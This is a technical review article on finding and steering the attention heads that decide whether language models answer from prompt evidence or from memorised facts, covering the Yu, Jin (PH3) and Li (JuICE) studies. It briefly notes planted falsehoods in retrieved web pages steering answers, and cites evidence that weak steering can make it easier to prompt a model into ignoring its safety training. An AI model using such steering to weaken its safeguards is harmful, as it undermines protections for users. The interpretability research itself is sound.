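# Finding and steering the attention heads that make language models use the evidence in their prompts

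## What attention heads do, and how they are found and changed

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and attention heads, which write a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to the current one. Only the heads move information between positions, so whatever a model takes from its prompt has to pass through them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts, have traced some uses of the prompt to particular heads, then changed those heads while the model was running to see whether its answers changed too.

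Much of this work starts with prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital ...". London is the in-context evidence, meaning information in the prompt that bears on the answer. Warsaw is the memorised answer, the one the model gives when the prompt supplies no evidence. The training data made Warsaw likely, and this tendency towards the memorised answer is called the pretraining prior. The first sentence of the prompt makes London more likely, because a text that has made a claim usually stays consistent with it. The prompt doesn't specify whether the model should answer from the text or from what it learned in training.

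Users sometimes want a model to answer from its prompt and sometimes from its training data. Someone who pastes in a new fact, a personal detail or a hypothetical case wants in-context grounding, which means an answer based on the evidence in the prompt, even where it contradicts the training data. But when a model reads web pages by strangers and one contains a planted falsehood, the user wants it to answer from its training data instead. Yu and colleagues mention both needs. A method that only pushes the model towards its prompt would help in the first case but make the model more likely to repeat the falsehood in the second.

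A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also includes contradictions between documents in the same prompt and inconsistencies within the model's memory, which appear when rewording a question changes the answer. Work on attention heads mostly concerns conflicts between prompt and memory.

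Whether a model follows the prompt or its memorised answer depends a good deal on the wording. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects earlier results, including a finding by Xie and colleagues (2024) that models followed a false but fluent passage 96% of the time. Text placed before a question can displace the memorised answer even without contradicting it. In tests by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on six models, this happened in over 60% of cases, whether or not the added passage was relevant.

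### Inside a head

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. Every head and feed-forward block reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the description of heads that most later work uses.

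Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters a layer. A head has four learned matrices, and three of them turn $x_j$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to $i$. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

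$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. A mask gives later positions no weight, since the model must not read ahead. The head then mixes the values by these weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back into the residual stream:

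$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Of the head's matrices, only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the weights $a_{ij}$, which determine where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$, which act together as the single matrix $W_O W_V$, determine what the head writes from those positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

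The separation matters because a head that attends to "Poland" need not write "Poland". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head, number 8 in layer 9, that carries the country name to the position where the model predicts the capital. This head can also do part of the factual recall, because its $W_O W_V$ matrix yields some of the right capitals when given only the vector for a country name. Another head, number 0 in layer 10, also carries the country name, but its matrix does not produce capitals this way. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a more general effect in InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Some of its heads raise the scores of words related to the one they attend to, so that attention to "pen" promotes "writing". Attention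 to the prompt can therefore deliver knowledge from training, so a head that attends to the prompt is not necessarily a grounding head.

All the heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up:

$$x_i^{\text{after attention}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

After the last layer, the model gives every token $t$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for that token. If $\Delta$ is the logit of Warsaw minus the logit of London, then the probability of Warsaw, counting only these two cities, is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Because the final residual stream is a sum, $\Delta$ is also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward block, so we can speak of a single head's contribution to an answer. A normalisation step before the scoring rescales the whole vector, so the terms are exact only once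 that scale is fixed.

### Copying by induction

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. It is the simplest mechanism that chooses what to copy based on the surrounding tokens, and it requires two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "is London" and the model begins its reply with "The capital of Poland is". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes some information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "London" records that "is" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the new "is" that matches this information. The induction head then attends to "London" and raises that token's logit.

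The rule relies on literal matches. In the example, a head that matched only on "is" would have two candidates, because "is" also appears in the question, followed by "the". Matching on "Poland is" leaves only "London". If the model instead answers with just a city name straight after "A:", the nearest literal match is the colon after "Q", which was followed by "What". Short-answer prompts must therefore depend on something looser than exact repetition.

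Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random sequences are a sensible test because the model cannot have memorised them. They argue that looser versions of the mechanism, which also match similar tokens, may account for most in-context learning. Their evidence for this covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments in which they switched heads off. They acknowledge that it is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. They also measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This is a different task from choosing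 London over Warsaw, and a head that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Finding the heads that matter

The search that takes the least compute scores heads by their attention patterns. An experimenter runs the model on many prompts, records how much weight each head at the answer position puts on "London", and ranks the heads. One run per prompt covers every head. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), classes this kind of scoring as correlational and suited to a first screening. It is correlational because, as the equations show, a head can attend strongly to a position without affecting the answer. This happens if the value at that position is close to zero, which is typical of an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives much attention but supplies little content. It also happens if $W_O W_V$ turns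 the value into something irrelevant to both cities, or if a later component cancels what the head wrote.

A head may even attend to a word and lower its logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit. Two others attend to the names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Ranking heads by attention would not separate these two groups.

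Logit attribution looks at what a head writes and ignores where it looks. Yu and colleagues take the head's result vector at the position of the prediction, multiply it by that head's slice of the output matrix to get $h_i$, and compute

$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot h_i$$

A positive result means that the head directly pushes the model towards Warsaw, and a negative result means that it pushes towards London. The researchers measured this for each of the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts. The model had answered half of these from memory and half from information in the prompt. The heads' roles varied from batch to batch, and the researchers looked for heads that pushed consistently in one direction.

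Logit attribution measures only direct effects, so it can miss a head that acts entirely through later heads. GPT-2 small has four such heads in the Mary and John task. They attend from the last position to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Removing these heads disrupts the name movers' attention, even though the four contribute little directly to either name's logit. The same could happen with evidence in a prompt. A head that marks the first sentence as relevant would score near zero if a different head copied "London".

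Causal tests change a component and measure the effect on the output. One such test, ablation, switches a head off or replaces its output with a neutral value to see what depends on it. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names, which removes the information about which person is which and keeps the rest.

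Path patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, for example with "Paris" in place of "London". The head's output from the Paris run then replaces its output in the London run, while all other heads keep their original outputs. If London's lead over Warsaw shrinks, the head has a direct causal effect on the answer. The experimenter then patches only the route from an earlier head into the query, key or value of a head already identified. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as working backwards from the output until the chain of heads explains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the four indirect heads this way.

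*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) screened a two-layer model by looking at its attention patterns, picked out two induction heads, and then ran a causal test of whether the paths through those heads matter. Patching the paths changed the model's loss, its prediction error, by an average of 0.702 per token, so the paths do matter.

Causal tests can mislead too, chiefly because other heads can compensate for the ones ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. This result could be misread as showing that the name movers are unimportant. The opposite error is to mistake a set of heads that can do the task for the whole mechanism. Their final set of 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference with every other head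 ablated. But when they deliberately searched for further heads to remove, they found removals after which the set and the full model differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. They left open whether heads commonly compensate for ablated ones in other tasks.

Compute also limits causal testing, because each test needs its own run of the model. Most researchers therefore screen the heads first and test only those that pass. If they screen by attention to the evidence, they miss any head that matters but doesn't attend to the evidence, since that head is never tested.

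### Changing a head while the model runs

The most direct intervention is head scaling, which multiplies the head's output $h_i$ by a number $\alpha$. A factor of 0 removes the head, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses what it writes. Yu and colleagues scale the value vectors instead, which is equivalent because $h_i$ is linear in the values. Scaling leaves the model's weights unchanged and can be switched on or off for each prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) sets $\alpha$ to 0 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, in a task where the prompt mentions Tokyo as the capital of Japan and then asks for the capital of China. Many heads have more than one function, and scaling impairs the others too because it affects everything the head writes. Zhang and colleagues add that finding a good $\alpha$ usually takes trial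 and error.

Attention steering edits the weights $a_{ij}$ to change how strongly chosen heads attend to chosen parts of the prompt. Each head's output is then a different weighted mix of the same value vectors. Someone has to specify which tokens are the evidence, and the result depends on what the head does with them. Attending more to "London" makes a copying head promote "London" as the answer, whereas a head that maps countries to capitals would promote "Warsaw" if it attended more to "Poland".

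It is also possible to leave the main model alone and contrast it with a copy whose heads are disabled. Both versions score the next token, and the final logit exaggerates the gap between them:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(t) = \ell_{\text{full}}(t) + \beta\,[\ell_{\text{full}}(t) - \ell_{\text{disabled}}(t)]$$

If the disabled heads bring in the evidence, the gap shows what the evidence contributed, and a positive $\beta$ gives that contribution more weight. This method requires a second run of the model for every token.

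An invented example shows what scaling does to an answer. Suppose two heads account for the whole difference between the scores of Warsaw and London. A memory head, which raises the score of the memorised answer during a knowledge conflict, adds 4 to Warsaw's lead. A context head, which raises the score of the answer in the prompt, subtracts 2.5. Warsaw therefore leads by 1.5, which gives it a probability of 0.82 if London is the only alternative.

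| Change | Memory head | Context head | Warsaw minus London | Probability of Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| Memory head halved | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Context head doubled | +4 | −5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Memory head removed | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

Contrast gives the same result as doubling here. Warsaw leads by 1.5 in the full model and by 4 with the context head disabled, so at $\beta = 1$ its new lead is 1.5 + (1.5 − 4) = −1.0.

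The arithmetic assumes that no other component reacts. In a real model, every later layer reads the altered residual stream, and a spare head may compensate, as in GPT-2 small. If halving the memory head's output causes a later head to add 1.5 in favour of Warsaw, Warsaw leads by 1.0, with a probability of 0.73, and the intervention appears to have barely worked. The effects of changing several heads may not add up either, as Li and colleagues (2025) found in work that *Memory vs. Context?* summarises. Logit attribution can therefore suggest which head to scale, but measuring the effect requires running the modified model.

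### What the experiments count

Most experiments report the shares of prompts that the model answers from the context and from memory, before and after the intervention. Yu and colleagues let the model write a full sentence and check which city appears in it. Shares of answers are less sensitive than logits. If an intervention lowers the probability of Warsaw from 0.82 to 0.55, a model that always outputs the more likely city will still answer Warsaw. A change in logits alone therefore doesn't prove that any user would see a different answer.

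The share of answers that are neither contextual nor memorised is easy to leave out, but it often determines how a result should be interpreted. If memorised answers fall from 60% to 20%, the model may have started using the evidence or producing nonsense. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) measures this share. It stayed below 10% in all the models tested when the authors blocked parts of the attention. In a different intervention on Ministral, which copies internal states from one layer into another, the share began to climb around layer 30. The authors suspect that the states copied from there no longer related to the original question.

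The remaining measure is damage to unrelated tasks, which determines whether an intervention is useful outside the laboratory. A head that supplies Warsaw may supply other facts too, and following the prompt on capital cities does not make up for becoming worse at arithmetic or summarising. The test is to run the changed model, with the same heads and the same $\alpha$, on tasks that were not used to choose them. Zhang and colleagues cite recent evidence that some methods of steering a model's internal states improve its behaviour superficially but do worse on robustness, and that weak ones may even make it easier to prompt a model into ignoring its safety training.

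## Context heads and memory heads in questions about capital cities

Capital cities suit a first experiment on knowledge conflicts because a country normally has one capital, and any other capital can serve as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues combined 254 country names (248 countries and six aliases) with 248 capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London. They tested these on six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on the four sizes of GPT-2.

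### How often the training data mention a country

Pythia's training text, the Pile, is open to researchers, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city occurs in its 210 million documents, and how many documents contain both. By each count, they sorted the prompts into ten groups of about 6,300, from rarest to most frequent. Beijing is in the top group of cities, and Guinea-Bissau and its capital, Bissau, are in the bottom group of pairs.

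Models give the memorised capital more often when the country in the question appears more often in the Pile. They also repeat the city in the false statement more often when that city is rare in the Pile. For example, they repeat Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more often than Beijing. The country's frequency can't explain this second effect, because the prompts pair each country with every capital. The effect of the country's frequency is harder to interpret, since countries that appear often in the Pile tend to have capitals that also appear often.

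Larger models gave the memorised answer more often overall. The increase began at smaller model sizes for the most frequently mentioned countries than for rarer ones. GPT-2 followed the same pattern, although Yu and colleagues had to use counts from the Pile because GPT-2's training data is unpublished.

### Reversing a single head

Logit attribution narrowed the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b to several candidates for the memory head and the context head. Yu and colleagues scaled each candidate on the same 200 prompts and for each role kept the one that changed the most answers in the intended direction. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15, written 15.7. The context head was 19.14, although the paper also prints it as 19.4 and 19.12.

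The best factor for head 15.7 was −0.7. Because a negative factor reverses the head's output, the result doesn't show the effect of removing the head. One of the paper's appendix plots labels the factor −1.5 instead, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to search for the value again.

Over the full set of prompts, this change raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The remaining answers, which named neither city, fell from 31% to about 10%. About a third of the net gain in in-context answers therefore came from prompts that the model had not been answering from memory. Yu and colleagues say their models name one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, but Pythia-1.4b did so only 69% of the time before the change.

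Most of the answers that named neither city repeated the country. Given the false statement that the capital of Antigua and Barbuda is Tirana, the unmodified model replied that Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda. With head 15.7 reversed, it replied "The capital of Antigua and Barbuda is Tirana." Reversing the head increased the number of replies beginning "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, more than 90% of the total, and 92% of those 57,440 replies went on to give the in-context city.

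The new opening makes the result harder to interpret, because a reply that starts "The capital of Poland is" repeats the words that came before "London" in the prompt, so an induction head can find an exact match and copy the city. Reversing head 15.7 may therefore have worked partly by changing how the reply begins, not only by lowering Warsaw's score. Yu and colleagues suspect that the change makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they did not test this.

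Later tests in *Memory vs. Context?* suggest that the opening isn't enough on its own. When a prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters preferred the in-context city at most 20% of the time, despite the same exact match. A fairer test of head 15.7 would start the reply with the same opening, with and without the intervention, and compare the cities that follow.

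Strengthening the context head achieved much less. In-context answers rose by 12 points and memorised answers fell by about 20, so the share naming neither city must have grown by about 8 points. The appendix gives the scaling factor as 10, which suggests that the weak result was not due to too small a factor. Strengthening head 15.7 to move the model towards its memory also had little effect, raising memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that scaling attention heads may not be enough for this because feed-forward blocks store much of the factual knowledge.

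The two ways of promoting the in-context answer also differed in their effect on rare and frequent names. Reversing the memory head made the model give the in-context answer at nearly the same rate across all ten frequency groups. Strengthening the context head left the frequency effects in place, and the model still seldom repeated a false capital that was common in the Pile.

### The words that head 15.7 writes

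To see what head 15.7 contributes, Yu and colleagues examined its combined matrix $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, w_k r_k^{\top}$$

In each part, the head reads the residual stream along the direction $r_k$ and writes along the direction $w_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The dot product of $w_k$ with a token's vector $u_t$ shows how much that direction raises the token's logit. The ten tokens with the highest values give a rough vocabulary for each direction.

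Many of the lists for head 15.7 are about places. One contains "Italian", "Naples" and "pasta", another "Greek" and "Athens", and a third "Japan", "Singapore" and "Tokyo". The lists for the context head are mostly punctuation and word fragments. Yu and colleagues conclude that head 15.7 supplies geographical information and doesn't represent a general preference for true statements.

They judged the lists by eye, and some of the lists for head 15.7 are mostly pairs of letters. The comparison head in this part of the paper is 19.4, but the scaling plots are for 19.14, so it is unclear whether both analyses concern the same head. Reversing a second memory head, 11.11, has a similar effect on the answers, but its lists show no geographical theme, so a head can have this effect without a readable geographical vocabulary.

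If head 15.7 is specific to geography, reversing it should not help with other subjects. Yu and colleagues tried this on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many kinds of facts, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". They kept only the facts that the model knew without the false statement, and reused the same heads and factors. The model gave fewer in-context answers, fewer memorised answers and more invalid answers.

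The failure is consistent with the geographical explanation but doesn't prove it, because CounterFact prompts also differ in form. They are unfinished sentences, while the prompts about capitals are questions. Without a version of CounterFact in question form, or a new search for the best factor, it is hard to separate the effect of the change in subject from that of the change in form.

### Scoring heads by path patching

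A year later, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) drew a more optimistic conclusion in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, using a method that removes many heads at once. They reused the questions about capitals and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. Their eight models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, two sizes of OPT, two of Pythia and two of LLaMA2, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

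They first traced how information reaches the last position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention from that position to one part of the prompt at a time, over a window of nine layers. The last position drew first on the relation in the question ("capital of"), then on the country, and in the middle and later layers on the false statement. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to the false city made the memorised answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country in the same sentence made it less likely. The false statement therefore helps the model recall the true capital by naming the country.

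When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name, so an answer that agrees with the model's memory can still come from the prompt.

To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues began with a score based on gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to small changes in a head's output $h$:

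$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,h^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for a chosen answer. The product inside the bars estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. For prompts that the model answers from memory, they subtracted the score for the in-context answer from the score for the memorised answer. A large difference marks a memory head. To find context heads, they used prompts that the model answers from the context and reversed the subtraction.

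In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, high context scores and high memory scores both appeared in the middle and later layers. The researchers took the 5% of heads with the highest scores of each kind, along with a random 5% of other heads, and checked which token each head promoted most. Memory heads more often promoted the memorised capital, while context heads more often promoted the capital given in the prompt.

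They nevertheless replaced the gradient score with path patching before trying to change the model's behaviour. They argue that a head's gradient mixes its own contribution with the influence of other heads. Path patching avoids this by holding the other heads at their original outputs. In their version, they run the model on the original prompt and replace one head's output at a time with its output from an altered prompt, which has a marker for an unknown word in place of the false capital.

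The score compares the lead of the in-context answer $c$ over the memorised answer $m$ in the original run with its lead in the patched run:

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(c) - P(m)) - (P_h(c) - P_h(m))\big]$$

$P$ denotes the model's predictions in the original run and $P_h$ those in the patched run. If the score is positive, the model favours the in-context answer less once the head no longer carries information about the false capital, so the head was supporting that answer. A negative score means the head was working against it. The altered prompt used to score heads for the memorised answer hides the country's name in both the statement and the question but keeps the false capital.

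The method, called PH3, ranks the heads by $S_c$ and sets the outputs of the lowest-scoring ones to zero. To promote memorised answers, it does the same with the other score. In both cases it removes heads without strengthening any. The researchers used 200 development prompts to choose the share of heads to remove, trying values from 1% to 15%, and 5% usually worked well. In GPT-2 XL, 5% is 60 heads, whereas Yu and colleagues changed one head in Pythia-1.4b.

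On World Capital, the dataset of capital questions, removing heads by PH3's new score raised the average share of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, compared with 55.5% for the gradient score. When the aim was to increase memorised answers instead, PH3 raised their share from 49.7% to 93.7%, compared with 72.1% for the gradient score.

### PH3 against a plain instruction

A fair test of PH3 has to include cheaper ways to change the answer. Jin and colleagues compared it with an instruction to answer from the given context, and with context-aware decoding, which gives more weight to the difference that the context makes to the model's predictions. They also tried PH3 on four further datasets without scoring the heads again. In World Capital D, GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten the false statement as a longer document. The other three ask for the official language of a place, the country of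 a city and the continent of a country. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these shares of in-context answers, in per cent:

| Dataset | No change | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | PH3 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50 | 85 | 78 | 89 | 98 |
| World Capital D | 40 | 54 | 60 | 69 | 81 |
| Official Language | 73 | 85 | 89 | 87 | 94 |
| Country | 62 | 82 | 89 | 88 | 96 |
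| Continent | 72 | 86 | 86 | 79 | 93 |

The two shares in one result behind the Continent row add up to 107%, so that result must contain a misprint, and the row's average for the instruction may be about a point too high.

On World Capital, the dataset Jin and colleagues used to choose the heads, PH3 beat the plain instruction by less than four points on average. On GPT-2 XL, PH3 scored 68.9%, well below the instruction's 87.5%. Adding a sentence to the prompt was therefore enough to get much of PH3's 38.5-point gain over the unmodified models. On the three datasets about other relations, context-aware decoding had a higher average than PH3 without removing any heads.

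PH3 had its clearest advantage on longer contexts. LLaMA2-7B gave the in-context answer to 4.0% of the questions in World Capital D, and the instruction lowered this to 2.2%. PH3 raised it to 73.4%, compared with 70.6% for context-aware decoding. Combining PH3 with the instruction also worked better on average than either alone on all five datasets, so removing the heads had an effect that the instruction did not.

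The case for PH3 is stronger when the aim is to make a model ignore a false statement. Telling the models to answer from internal memory reduced memorised answers on World Capital from an average of 49.7% to 20.8%, possibly because most of them had no training in following instructions. A current chat model might respond quite differently. Context-aware decoding, as Jin and colleagues used it, can only make a model rely more on the context. Jin and colleagues also reached 93.7%, compared with the 50% that Yu and colleagues reached by strengthening one memory head, although the models and the selection of questions differ.

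Some failures don't show in the averages. Before any intervention, nearly every answer in these datasets is one of the two expected ones, so other answers that appear afterwards are a side effect. On Continent, PH3 cut OPT-1.3B's in-context answers from 80.8% to 44.1% and its memorised answers from 19.2% to 1.6%, so more than half of its answers were neither. The problem was milder for Pythia-6.9B on World Capital D, where memorised answers fell by about 40 points, but in-context answers rose by only 5, and over a third of the answers were neither. For Pythia-12B on the same dataset, in-context answers fell slightly, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

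Jin and colleagues also tried PH3 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of open questions, each with five retrieved passages of which at least one was relevant. This is closer to ordinary use, since the passages come from a search and nobody has planted a false answer. They report an average gain of 6.2 points in recall, which measures whether the model's reply contains the correct answer. That matches the gain from PH3 and the instruction together, on the three models tested:

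| Model | No change | Instruction | PH3, 3% of heads | PH3, 5% of heads | PH3 at 3% with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 56.7 |

PH3 alone added 4.8 points on average, and the instruction alone added 2.4. Removing 5% of the heads, the share that usually suited the questions about capitals, added only 2.6 points, probably because some of the additional heads removed are needed for these questions but not for questions about capitals.

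### Whether the heads are general

Jin and colleagues infer from these results that PH3 finds universal memory heads and context heads, whereas Yu and colleagues had concluded that the heads they found were specific to a subject. The experiments test quite different things, so the two conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

Languages, countries and continents are all closely related to capitals. A head like 15.7, which promotes words such as "Italian" and "Greek", could supply official languages as easily as places. Success on these datasets therefore shows that the heads work for several relations within geography. It doesn't explain the failure on CounterFact, where the questions cover companies, people and dates, and Jin and colleagues did not test PH3 on that dataset. The gain on Natural Questions is better evidence that the heads work beyond geography, since its questions can be about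 any subject. But the gain is modest, and recall doesn't measure whether the model overrode a memorised answer.

Removing dozens of heads may also work on more subjects than reversing one simply because a larger set covers more subjects, which would make a collection of specialised heads look universal. One could test this by scoring heads separately on capitals and, for example, company founders, then measuring how much the two sets of highest-scoring heads overlap.

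Neither study measured the damage to unrelated abilities. Yu and colleagues saw no substantial change in text quality on their narrow task, even though the intervention changed the opening of most replies. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they remove may have other functions and that the effect on the model's original abilities remains unexplored. OPT-1.3B's answers about continents suggest that the damage can be serious even on a closely related task.

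Both are early results on old models. Yu and colleagues scaled a head only in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the newest model family Jin and colleagues used was LLaMA2, from 2023.

### Model size, wording and added text

*Memory vs. Context?*, published in September 2026, repeats the behavioural half of the first study, the questions about capitals, on 31 models, including newer ones such as Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Ministral-3 models with up to 14 billion. It adds five other relations, such as the author of a book and the founder of a company, but does not repeat the scaling of heads.

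Larger models still tended to give the memorised answer more often. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between size and memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for sports, books and companies. This is partly because smaller models know fewer of the answers. Even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, so when they repeat a false author, the prompt is not overriding a memorised answer. Capitals are a better test, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recall 85% or more of them.

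By the paper's criterion, 17 of the 31 models gave the memorised capital more often for countries whose names are more common. The paper measured this with a general word-frequency list in place of counts from the training data, which are not public for most of these models. In Pythia-12B, the share of memorised answers rose from 10.9% for the rarest tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most common. There was no such trend in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-14B result is weak evidence, because the model gave the memorised capital in at most 2.4% of cases in every group, too few for a difference between groups to show. The version of Qwen3-14B without post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant) is more informative, because it gave the memorised capital in 21% to 32% of cases and there was still no rise.

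The paper suggests that Qwen3 may have stored even rare capitals firmly because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. If so, the frequency effect would be limited to models with comparatively little training. The other explanation it offers is that the word-frequency list may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training data.

Post-training lowered the rate of memorised answers about capitals by an average of 10 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, the rate rose by 41.4 points in the instruction-tuned versions and fell by 13.8 points in the versions trained for reasoning.

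Changing the wording of the question had a larger effect than any of these. With the original question, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, the model preferred the memorised capital 95% of the time. This figure is from the body of the paper; the abstract lists changes of up to 80 points. GPT-2 was much less sensitive, with differences of 7 to 16 points between the five wordings. Yu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both selected their heads using only the question-and-answer form, so they could not have seen how much their results depend on it.

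Text that has nothing to do with the question can also change the answer. In Pythia-2.8b, placing a paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. In the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, the same paragraph lowered the share by 38.8 points. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the share in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points.

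Distance from the question doesn't explain the Pythia result as one might expect. Pythia-2.8b gave the in-context answer only 41% of the time when the plant paragraph was moved to the front, so that the false statement came directly before the question. The authors point out that a simple account based on induction heads would predict more copying from a statement that has just appeared. Repetition had a strong and regular effect. When the false capital was stated twice, every Pythia model gave the in-context answer between 85% and 97% of the time.

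The variation most relevant to grounding negated the statement. Given "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160m still preferred London in 97% of cases, about as often as when the statement said London was the capital. In Pythia-12B, the negation cut the share from 51% to 9%. Pythia-160m, the smallest model, was evidently copying a city from the prompt regardless of what was said about it, and the original experiments would have counted every such answer as use of the context.

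In all the families, the preference for one answer or the other could be read from the residual stream only in the second half of the layers. This is consistent with the position of head 15.7 in a 24-layer model, and with the later layers where Jin and colleagues found opposing heads. It does not show whether the same heads would stay responsible under another wording, and the paper cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which context heads and memory heads switched roles after slight changes to the conflict.

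## Heads that carry both context and memory

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the most influential heads contribute to both the answer from the context and the answer from memory, and that the text a head receives determines which answer it favours. This challenges the labels "context head" and "memory head", which imply that a head keeps one role. Their steering method, JuICE, is meant to allow for heads that change roles.

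### Heads that change role

Li and colleagues asked Gemma-2b about capitals with three kinds of prompt. Clean prompts contained no false statement. Others opened with one false sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing", or with a false passage, a fluent paragraph praising Beijing as the heart of France. The researchers set one head's output at a time to zero and measured how the probability of each answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal most raised the in-context answer after a false sentence, numbered by layer and head, with the changes in percentage points:

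| Head removed | In-context answer, false sentence | In-context answer, false passage | Memorised answer, false sentence | Memorised answer, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15.6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

After a false sentence, all four heads behave as memory heads, because removing them strengthens the in-context answer. (The paper calls them context heads, the reverse of Jin and colleagues' usage.) After a false passage, heads 9.3 and 13.5 behave as context heads.

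Li and colleagues also removed larger parts of the model. Removal raised the memorised answer's probability on all three kinds of prompt for only six of the 26 attention modules, one feed-forward block and no complete layer. This is weaker evidence, because the intact model gives the memorised answer a high probability on clean prompts and almost none after a false passage, so nearly any damage will lower the first probability and raise the second.

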